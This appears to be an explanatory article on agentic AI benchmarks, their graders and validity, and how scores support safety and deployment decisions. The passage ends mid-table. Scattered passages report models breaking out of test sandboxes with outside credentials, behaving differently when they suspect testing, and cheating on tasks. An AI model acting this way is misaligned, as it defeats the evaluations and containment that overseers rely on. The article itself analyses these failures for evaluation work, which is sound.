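# Agentic benchmarks as evidence in AI safety and deployment decisions: what they measure and how reliable they are

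## What an agentic benchmark is and how its score is produced

An agentic benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI agents. An agent here is a large language model together with software that lets it act on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files, clicking through a website or changing an order in a shop's database. The agent works on each task over many steps, a grader checks the result, and the score is usually the share of tasks the agent passes. Companies report these scores when they release a model, and some also use them to judge risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), for example, lists a set of programming tasks among the tests the company used to track how far its models could work autonomously. At the time, autonomy was a risk category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs.

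### How it differs from a question-and-answer test

In most older benchmarks, a model answers questions and a program compares its answers with a key. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, works this way. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two differences in testing an agent. Someone has to build an environment for the agent to work in and supply its tools, which takes far more setup than a question does. The result may also be a code change, an edited website or a page of text, which a program cannot check by simply comparing it with a key.

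An agent also acts on the results of its own earlier actions, so one wrong step can spoil everything after it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this point in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which also defines the basic terms. A trial is one attempt at a task. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including every message, tool call and intermediate result. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. The transcript and outcome can disagree. For example, a booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation.

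### One run, from bug report to score

SWE-bench is a good benchmark to follow through a whole run because it is widely used and its parts are easy to see. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from twelve popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. They kept the pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (typically a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's test files. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each change, and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing or the code would not install or run. That left 2,294 tasks.

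One of these tasks concerns sympy, a Python library for algebra, and OpenAI later cited this task as an example of a sound one. The **task statement** is the text of the issue. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code refers to the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The user includes the few lines needed to reproduce the crash. Most issues are longer than this one, and the average length is 195 words.

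The **environment** is everything the agent can inspect and change. Here it is a working copy of sympy's code from just before the real fix. Evaluators now usually put it inside a container, an isolated software setup that they can recreate for every trial. Excluding test files, the average SWE-bench codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, while the average human fix changes 33 lines in one or two files, so much of the work is finding the code to change.

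A language model by itself only produces text. The **scaffold**, which some writers call an agent harness, gives the model the issue and a list of tools, executes the commands the model writes, and feeds the results back. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a popular scaffold called SWE-agent, which has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editing tool that checks the code for errors, and a search tool. A benchmark score depends on both the model and the scaffold. Brand and Denain report that on the 500-task version of SWE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23% of tasks with SWE-agent and 33.2% with another scaffold, Agentless.

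The agent then takes **actions**. On the sympy task, it might search the code for `kernS`, open the file, run the user's example to see the crash, edit a few lines and run the example again. It repeats this loop until it declares the work finished or reaches a limit on steps or cost. The first SWE-bench experiments did not use this loop. Jimenez and colleagues used a search algorithm to select relevant files, pasted them into the prompt, and had the model write its whole fix in a single response. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues that way. Other researchers later ran agents on the same tasks.

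What the agent hands in is a patch, a file that states which lines to change. This is the part of the **final state** that counts, and the grader ignores how the agent arrived at it. The **grader** applies the patch to the old code and runs two groups of tests, neither of which the agent has seen:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new. For the sympy task, the test calls `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` and requires the result to equal `2*x/(x-1)`.
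- Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, passed before the change and must still pass after it. They catch a patch that repairs one function and breaks another. A SWE-bench task has a median of 51 of them.

Every test in both groups has to pass. If one fails, the task counts as unsolved, however close the patch came. The benchmark score is then a plain average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

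where *N* is the number of tasks and *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the agent solved task *i* and 0 if it did not. Evaluators who run each task several times replace *r<sub>i</sub>* with the fraction of trials that succeeded. Every task has equal weight, so a two-line correction adds as much to the score as a change across five files. (Time horizons, which rate models by how long a task takes a skilled person, are one way round this.)

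### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Two later benchmarks apply the same method to the same kind of source. One is SWE-bench Verified, for which OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of the original tasks. Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and, separately, on how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. This deliberately strict rule, together with other problems the reviewers raised, eliminated 68.3% of the sample. The final set has 500 tasks. The reviewers also estimated how long each task would take an experienced engineer, and Brand and Denain put about 90% of the set at under an hour. Nearly half the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

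When OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it reported a score of 33.2% for GPT-4o. By February 2026, the best reported score was 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, citing faulty tests and signs that models had seen solutions during training.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) also draws on the history of real software projects, but the team started from pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of the code) that together capture the resolution of an issue. The changes to test files within each pair became the tests, and the other changes became the reference solution. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these tasks, 731 are public, 858 are kept private to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones, and 276 come from the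 private code of startups. The public projects all have "copyleft" licences, which the team expected to discourage companies from training on the code.

OpenAI discarded vague issues, while Deng and colleagues had people rewrite them, add a list of requirements and, where the tests call a new function by name, state that name. Their tasks are also larger. They excluded trivial edits, and the average reference solution is 107 lines across four files. The best result they report on the public set is 43.6%, by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a limit of 50 turns.

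### Four other designs

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents as customer-service workers on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's database. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the one correct final state and tell the customer the required facts, such as the amount of a refund.

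**WebArena** has 812 tasks on working imitations of a web shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system, plus a map and a copy of Wikipedia. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) host all of these themselves so that the pages do not change between runs. Some tasks require an answer ("when was the last time I bought shampoo") and others require an action, so the grader checks either the agent's reply or the state of the site.

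**OSWorld** (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well an agent uses a desktop computer, mostly through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes. Its 369 tasks involve programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor, and each starts from a prepared state, with files in place and windows open. Each task has its own script that checks the result, for example by opening the finished spreadsheet or reading the browser's cookies. Computer science students completed about 72% of the tasks.

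**Terminal-Bench** tests models on command-line tasks, and version 2.0 has 89 of them. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of each task: a written instruction, a container, a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows one valid way to complete the task. The tasks span sixteen categories, including security, data science and games, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026). The standard scaffold, Terminus 2, gives the model only a terminal.

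### Kinds of grader

Unit tests suit software because the grader can run the code on an input and compare the output with the correct one. The SWE-bench family uses unit tests, and Terminal-Bench also relies on test programs. State checks apply the same idea to tasks that produce something other than code. The grader inspects the database, files or settings after the agent has finished. Because it examines only the result, the agent may take any route to it.

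Answers in words are harder to score. WebArena has three rules for them, listed here from strictest to most lenient. The first accepts only a reply identical to the reference, which is reasonable when the question asks for a customer's name. The second requires certain strings, such as a name and an email address, to appear somewhere in the reply. The third is for replies that could take many forms, and it uses GPT-4 to judge whether the agent's answer means the same as the reference. For example, a walking time of "2h58min" can match "2 hour 58 minutes".

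None of these seven benchmarks uses people to grade runs. Human grading is more common where quality is a matter of professional judgement. In GDPval, for example, experts write the tasks and trained reviewers assess each piece of work as a whole. OpenAI describes GDPval as an alternative to automatically scored tests.

Anthropic compares three kinds of grader. Code-based graders are cheap, fast and repeatable, but they can reject a valid solution that their author did not foresee. Models used as graders can handle open-ended work, but they cost more, their verdicts may vary between runs, and they need to be checked against human experts. Human experts are the standard for judging the other two, but they are slow and expensive. Many evaluators combine several graders on one task and require either a pass from every grader or a weighted total above a threshold.

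A mechanical grader still depends on the human judgement used in writing the task. τ-bench can grade by comparing two databases only because Yao and colleagues made sure that each task has only one correct outcome. They wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, ran an agent on it, checked the transcript for ambiguities and revised the instruction. They ran each retail task more than 40 times, then re-examined every task with a success rate at or near zero. Writing OSWorld's 134 different checking functions took the same kind of work.

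### Capability and conduct

Capability tests, such as SWE-bench, WebArena, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench, measure whether an agent can do what it has been told to do. Conduct tests measure what an agent will do when it has more than one option, for instance whether it refuses a harmful request or follows a rule that hinders its task. AgentHarm tests conduct by giving the agent harmful requests, and AgentDojo does so by hiding an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads.

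τ-bench sits somewhere between the two, since following the company's policy is part of the job. Its grader sees only some of the rules, however. Suppose the policy obliges the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before it processes a return, and the agent goes ahead without asking. The database ends up in the correct state and the trial passes. Yao and colleagues give this very case, and describe a pass as possibly necessary but not sufficient for a successful episode. Catching the breach would take a grader that reads the transcript. Anthropic sketches one for a refund task: besides confirming that the refund went through, it requires that the agent called the identity-check tool and that the refund came to no more than 100 dollars.

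A grader can also fail an agent that solved the problem in a way the task's author didn't expect. On a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the author had planned. The grader marked the trial as a failure. That result understates the model's capability, but whether an airline would want an agent that looks for loopholes in its policy is a separate question about conduct.

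The two kinds of test also require different amounts of evidence. A single genuine success is enough to show that an agent can do a task. A claim about how it will behave over thousands of conversations depends on how often it misbehaves in testing and how varied the test situations were, so one well-behaved trial is very little evidence. A high score on some tests, such as a test of breaking into computer systems, may be the reason to hold a model back.

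## How benchmark scores are used to argue that a model is safe or ready to deploy

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds, in fields such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The company has to find out whether a new model has reached a threshold, and much of the evidence comes from tests. A benchmark score can therefore affect who gets to use a model and what the model will do for them.

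### Policies, system cards and law

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has Critical Capability Levels, and the company runs "early warning" evaluations meant to alert it before a model reaches one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two levels for chemical and biological weapons in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

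Companies report their findings in a system card, a document they publish with a model on its capabilities, risks and safeguards. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and none as High in AI self-improvement. When it released new versions of two of them in August, OpenAI reported the same levels and wrote that it had put the same safeguards in place "based on that assessment". Only some of the scores in a card are used to set these levels. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, lists the evaluations used to assess a threshold separately from "additional informational assessments".

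Article 55 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act does not name benchmarks or passing scores, and public benchmarks are a poor match for the risks it addresses. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the Act's taxonomy of model capabilities. Of the coverage relevant to the Act, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned the reliability of its performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Companies test some of these abilities themselves, particularly AI research, but outsiders cannot rerun private tests as they can public benchmarks.

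In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken and withdrew its advice to use the benchmark. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that flawed evaluations "can give a false understanding of capabilities, misrepresenting safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has since made such arguments part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

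### Four arguments

System cards usually give the scores and the finding without explaining the steps between them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more explicit than most. It uses eight numbered claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (roughly, acting on aims nobody intended them to have). The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most uses of benchmark scores rely on one of four simpler arguments.

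A developer makes an **inability argument** when it gives a low score as a reason for not adding safeguards:

1. Any model with dangerous ability X would score at least T on this test.
2. This model scored below T.
3. Therefore this model lacks X, and the developer can release it without the safeguards that X would require.

OpenAI made this type of argument when it found that GPT-5.6 was below the Critical cyber level, citing tests in which the models failed to complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets.

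A **threshold argument** uses a high score as a reason for adding safeguards:

1. Any model that scores at least T on this test has X.
2. This model scored at least T.
3. The developer's policy requires certain safeguards for a model with X.
4. Therefore the developer must have those safeguards in place before release.

In November, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level in AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol had not. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in his newsletter review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying that it applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models.

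The first premises of these two arguments are different claims, and a test may support one without supporting the other. Anyone able to design a dangerous virus would presumably pass a written virology exam, so a failing score is good evidence of inability. A passing score is much weaker evidence of ability, because many people who know the textbook could not do the laboratory work. By contrast, a model that completes a simulated attack on a well-defended network has shown a dangerous ability, while one that fails may still be able to give an attacker a great deal of help with individual steps.

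In a **safe-conduct argument**, the score is a measure of behaviour:

1. The agent had many chances to misbehave in this test and took few of them.
2. It will behave in use as it did in the test.
3. Therefore it will rarely misbehave in use, and people can trust it with this work.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that an agent is supposed to stay in. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The model used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious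 misaligned behaviour as another of its models, Sol. This is an improvement, but it does not show whether the remaining number is small enough. OpenAI also chose to monitor Astra for misalignment whenever outside customers use it with tools, so it did not rely on the score alone.

The last is the **model-choice argument**, which a company makes when it decides which model to buy or put into a product:

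1. Model A scored higher than model B on this test.
2. The two models would rank the same way on the company's own work.
3. A's lead is worth any difference in price and speed.
4. Therefore the company should deploy A.

When developers launch a model, they encourage buyers to compare models by benchmark score and cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Sol comes within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. A buyer who cared only about that kind of coding would have good reason to pick Sol despite its lower score.

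### What the arguments assume

Six premises lie behind these arguments, though each argument depends on them in its own way.

| Premise | Inability | Threshold | Safe conduct | Model choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and grader are sound | Right solutions must not fail | Wrong solutions must not pass | The grader must catch misconduct | Errors must affect both models alike |
| The score was earned | Matters little, since cheating raises the score | Needed | Good behaviour must not be put on for the test | Needed for both models |
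| The score would repeat | Needed near the threshold | Needed near the threshold | Needed, over many trials | Needed when the gap is small |
| The score is near the model's best | Essential | Not needed | Not needed; behaviour in normal use matters | Both models must get equal effort |
| Tasks resemble the real case | The test must not be harder than the real route to harm | The test must not be much easier than the real thing | Needed | Needed, for the buyer's own work |
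| The threshold is in the right place | Needed | Needed | Someone must decide what rate is tolerable | Only a minimum standard |

Mistakes in setting up a test can be as serious as mistakes in grading it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reported that an error in a simulated network attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute gave two OpenAI models more access at the start than the researchers had intended. How evaluators count cheating can matter even more. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete, and its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

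Good behaviour in a conduct test is like an unearned score if the model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, Help Net Security reports. The 3.1% figure for sandbox escapes may therefore reflect a real change in the model, a better ability to tell when it is being tested, or both.

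Evaluations of capability and conduct differ most clearly in whether they need to measure a model's best performance. For the August versions of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings the models would have in deployment, because most use happens at those settings. This is a sensible way to estimate everyday behaviour, but it would be a bad way to show that a model cannot do something, since an attacker would choose the highest setting available.

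A test can also be useful without resembling ordinary use. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks for disallowed content from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. To estimate rates for average traffic, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. When it tested the method on GPT-5.5 itself, the estimates typically differed from that model's real record by a factor of 1.2. However, the method was used on chat replies, and it is harder to replay the work of an agent whose early actions change what it encounters later.

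No score can determine where to put the threshold. Anthropic changed its thresholds for both AI research and new biological and chemical weapons between one risk report and the next. There is also a dispute over whether one of its models is below the AI research threshold. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said that the company's internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that after this estimate Anthropic could not confidently place Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. The estimate is for a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. Even if it were for Mythos 5.2, it could not establish whether the speedup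 had reached 2 times, because its range includes values on both sides of 2.

Every argument depends on several premises, so moderate doubts about each premise can leave little confidence in the conclusion. Caban gives the example of a test that keeps 70% of its validity when someone writes the tasks, 80% when simulated users replace real ones and 75% at the grading stage. Multiplying these figures gives 42%. He presents the multiplication as a rule of thumb, and he could not quantify the loss of validity at the grading stage for any of the five benchmark set-ups he studied.

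### Which errors are dangerous

Suppose a model can truly do a share *p* of the tasks, and the grader passes a share *a* of its wrong solutions and fails a share *b* of its right ones. The measured score *s* is then:

$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

When a benchmark measures a dangerous ability, an inflated score leads to caution, but a deflated score can let a dangerous model through. For example, a hypothetical policy might require safeguards for any model that can do more than 50% of the tasks. A model that can do 60% needs the safeguards, but if the grader wrongly fails 30% of its correct solutions, it scores 42%, and the developer uses an inability argument to release it without them. A model that can do only 40% doesn't need the safeguards, but if the grader wrongly passes a quarter of its incorrect solutions, it scores 55%, and the developer adds them anyway.

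Conduct scores work in the opposite direction, because a high score is reassuring. If the grader misses violations or the agent recognises the test, the agent looks more trustworthy than it is. A conduct test that marks harmless actions as violations leads to extra supervision and perhaps a delayed release.

Model choice depends on whether the errors are the same for both models. If the grader has the same error rates for models A and B, the gap between their scores is

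$$s_A - s_B = (1-a-b)(p_A - p_B)$$

If false passes and false fails occur at the same rates for both models, and the two rates add up to less than 1, the better model still scores higher on average, but by a smaller margin that chance can more easily reverse. Errors that favour one model can put the weaker one ahead. Suppose A can do 50% of the tasks and B can do 55%, but A also cheats to pass a fifth of the tasks it cannot do. A then scores 60%, and the buyer picks the weaker model. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same inflated score would only make the developer more careful.

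OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 can create friction for ordinary users, and Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filters will block some harmless requests. A developer has to weigh this inconvenience against the harm a dangerous model could do without safeguards. If needless safeguards do harm *C*, and effective safeguards would prevent harm *H* from a dangerous model, they are worth having whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds *C*/*H*, which is 2% if *H* is 50 times *C*. This helps to explain why both companies often say that they "treat" a model as having a capability, which commits them to the safeguards without requiring them to prove that the model has it. An inability argument has to meet a much higher standard, because under the same assumptions the developer would need to be at least 98% sure that the model is not dangerous.

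### A determination in practice: Mythos 5.2 and new weapons

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 is an inability argument that drew on much besides benchmark scores. It followed similar decisions about two other models. On 1 September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, it placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 as well, partly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. Comparing a model with an earlier one saves work, but it also passes on any mistake in the earlier judgement. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, describes the same approach in the July card for Opus 5. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was below certain thresholds because its abilities were roughly similar to those of Mythos, which had not passed them.

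The evidence that Mowshowitz quotes from the new card for Mythos 5.2 comes from an exercise in which teams of people worked with the model on two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Graders then rated the teams' reports. Such an exercise comes closer than a benchmark to testing whether the model can replace scarce experts, which is the question in the policy.

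Some results suggested that the model helped considerably. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other scenario, said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. These figures are people's estimates of how the work would have gone without the model, so they are weaker evidence than a timed comparison with teams that did not have it.

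Other results counted against CB-2. No report from this model or an earlier one had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated report overall came from a team that already had expertise in phages. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that had little to do with the problem. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but a poor judge of novelty and of which technical details mattered.

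The teams reported significant operational problems, and Anthropic says that some of these may have come from the product and its tools rather than from the model's abilities. If so, the exercise may have understated what the model could do for a team with better software. This weakens the inability argument, and an error in this direction is dangerous because it could make an unsafe model look safe.

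Anthropic therefore released the same underlying model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable is open to all users and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks and pass them to Opus 5, although in early testing they blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1's filters had.

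Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but he objects to how Anthropic reached that conclusion. In his account, the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up a little since the last model, and then judges by feel. He wants to know what result would have put the model over the threshold, and he doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in a later model.

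## Validity: what must hold for a score to support a claim

Nobody can directly measure whether a model could replace a scarce expert, which is the question behind Anthropic's CB-2 level. Social scientists call such a quality a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which anyone can measure, and applies the term to language models' capabilities, so coding ability and mathematical reasoning are constructs too.

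Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the construct. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed it to measure qualities such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes several ways to check it. An evaluator can ask whether the tasks cover every important part of the construct (content validity), whether they resemble real settings (ecological validity) and whether scores predict later performance (predictive validity). An evaluator can also compare tests. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity), and their scores should agree less closely with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

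### Validity belongs to a use of a score

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) argues that evaluators should validate a proposed interpretation or use of the scores rather than the test itself. They should write out the whole argument from test results to conclusion, then check that nothing is missing and that each assumption is plausible. More ambitious claims need more evidence. Kane also holds that harmful consequences can make a use unacceptable, so evidence for an interpretation does not automatically justify a use. For example, a test may accurately measure a model's knowledge of biology and still be a bad reason to block every biology question.

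Whether a score is good evidence depends on the claim it is used to support. The browser section of OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, has 46 tasks, and many of its checks look for particular elements on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those websites had broken 13 of the tasks. Suppose an agent passes 30 of the 46, or 65%. If the other checks are sound, this is good evidence that the agent can do at least half of the tasks, since the broken checks only turn successes into failures. It is poor evidence that the agent can do no more than 70%, because if the agent also did the 13 broken tasks correctly, its true score is 93%. The score is no evidence that the agent works without doing damage, because OSWorld's checks cover only the parts of the computer relevant to the task, so an agent could delete an unrelated file and still pass.

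Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics. They are more doubtful of the more ambitious claim that the score measures logical reasoning.

Researchers who applied Kane's approach to TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, divided the argument into six inferences, which *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) lists. OpenAI's use of SWE-bench Verified to help track model autonomy would need all six:

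1. **Domain definition:** fixing reported bugs in Python projects is a fair sample of the work that matters for autonomy.
2. **Evaluation:** the tests pass correct patches and reject wrong ones.
3. **Generalisation:** the model would score about the same on a rerun, or on other tasks of the same kind.
4. **Explanation:** the model passes because it can program, and not, for example, because it remembers the fix.
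5. **Extrapolation:** a model that scores well here can also work alone on longer and messier projects.
6. **Utilisation:** the score is a good enough reason to add safeguards or leave them out.

Kane warns that strong evidence for one step cannot make up for a weak step elsewhere. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that in AI the steps may not even connect, because different groups often produce the evidence in separate studies that someone later combines. For example, SWE-bench tests whether models can resolve software issues, so anyone who uses its scores to support a claim about autonomy still has to supply evidence for that step.

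Evaluators can easily miss a change in how a score is used. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that combining test results with rates from deployment creates a new use, which needs its own evidence. For example, an evaluator might multiply the rate of misconduct in a test by the number of tasks users are expected to set. This calculation is sound only if the test situations are about as likely to elicit misconduct as the real ones.

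Some theorists still hold the older view that validity is a property of the test, which is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats the two views as compatible because the older one concerns what validity is, while Kane's concerns how to establish it. Kane's view is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, because it requires the developer to state what the score is supposed to justify.

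### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues propose two conditions that apply to agentic benchmarks in particular. **Task validity** means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability the task is supposed to test. **Outcome validity** means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Together they link the capability to the score:

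$$\text{has the capability} \iff \text{completes the task} \iff \text{passes the grader}$$

Each "if and only if" can fail in two directions, and the audited benchmarks contain examples of all four failures.

An agent may pass a task without having the capability the task is meant to test. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an agent that does nothing and still passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, although it has no information about the ticketing rules. The test environment may also prevent a capable agent from passing. WebArena's imitation websites limit how quickly a visitor can make requests, which has stopped agents from completing tasks they might otherwise have solved.

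A grader may also pass incorrect work. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the language model acting as grader accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. Graders that run code can make the same mistake, as when SWE-bench's tests miss a fault in a patch.

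A benchmark can also fail an agent that gives a reasonable answer. In BIRD, agents translate questions into database queries, and the benchmark compares each query's result with that of a single reference query. One question asks for the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one, so BIRD can fail an agent whose query is a fair reading of the question.

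The two conditions are an ideal. The first treats a capability as something an agent either has or lacks, but agents often complete a task on some attempts and fail on others. The definitions also depend on what counts as the task, as τ-bench shows.

### The agent that does nothing

The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks. In 19 of them (38%), the customer asks for something the agent must refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the booking, sees that the rules forbid the change and refuses. The correct final database is identical to the starting one, and the grader requires no particular words in the reply, so an agent that stops immediately, without reading the request, passes all 19 tasks. It scores 38%, higher than the 35% that Zhu and colleagues cite for an agent built on GPT-4o. In the retail part, the agent that stops immediately passes only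 6% of tasks.

A score of 40% means 20 passes out of 50. If *f* is the share of refusal tasks an agent passes and *g* is its share of the other 31, then

$$s = 0.38f + 0.62g$$

and very different agents can reach the same total:

| Agent | Refusal tasks passed (of 19) | Other tasks passed (of 31) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites the whole database to every customer | 19 | 1 | 40% |
| Passes about two in five of each kind | 8 | 12 | 40% |
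| Never refuses, but handles most permitted requests | 0 | 20 | 40% |

Zhu and colleagues tested the first agent; the other two are hypothetical. The first passes one more task than the idle agent because the extra task's required answer is text copied from the database. An airline would not want to deploy the first agent, which helps almost nobody, or the third, which grants requests it should refuse, but the total score does not distinguish them. Rerunning the tasks would not help, because the idle agent passes the same 19 every time.

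Subtracting 38 points from every score would be the wrong correction, because an agent that tries to help can fail the refusal tasks by wrongly changing the ticket. The GPT-4o agent scored less than the idle one, but it may have completed many bookings that the idle agent could not. τ-bench therefore overstates an idle agent's performance by 38 points, but other agents may gain much less. Reporting the refusal tasks separately from the others would make the score easier to interpret. A stricter grader could also check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it was refusing.

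Zhu and colleagues present this as a failure of task validity in their introduction but put it under outcome validity in their detailed scoring. Either is defensible, depending on how the task is defined. If the task is only to leave the booking unchanged, the idle agent has completed it without the capability. But if the agent must recognise a forbidden request and refuse it, it has not completed the task and the grader is wrong.

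### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

To help others find such problems, Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They collected 17 agentic benchmarks that leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won awards at academic conferences. They combined lessons from these with published reports of faults, established practice in fields such as software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist has sections on task validity, outcome validity and reporting.

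They applied it to ten of the 17, choosing popular benchmarks with public code that covered a range of abilities. Four were SWE-bench Verified, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. The others were BIRD, SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs), KernelBench (code for graphics processors), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), Cybench (security exercises) and GAIA (questions for a general assistant). Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. The item-by-item marks give these totals:

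| Requirement | Number that failed | Which |
|---|---|---|
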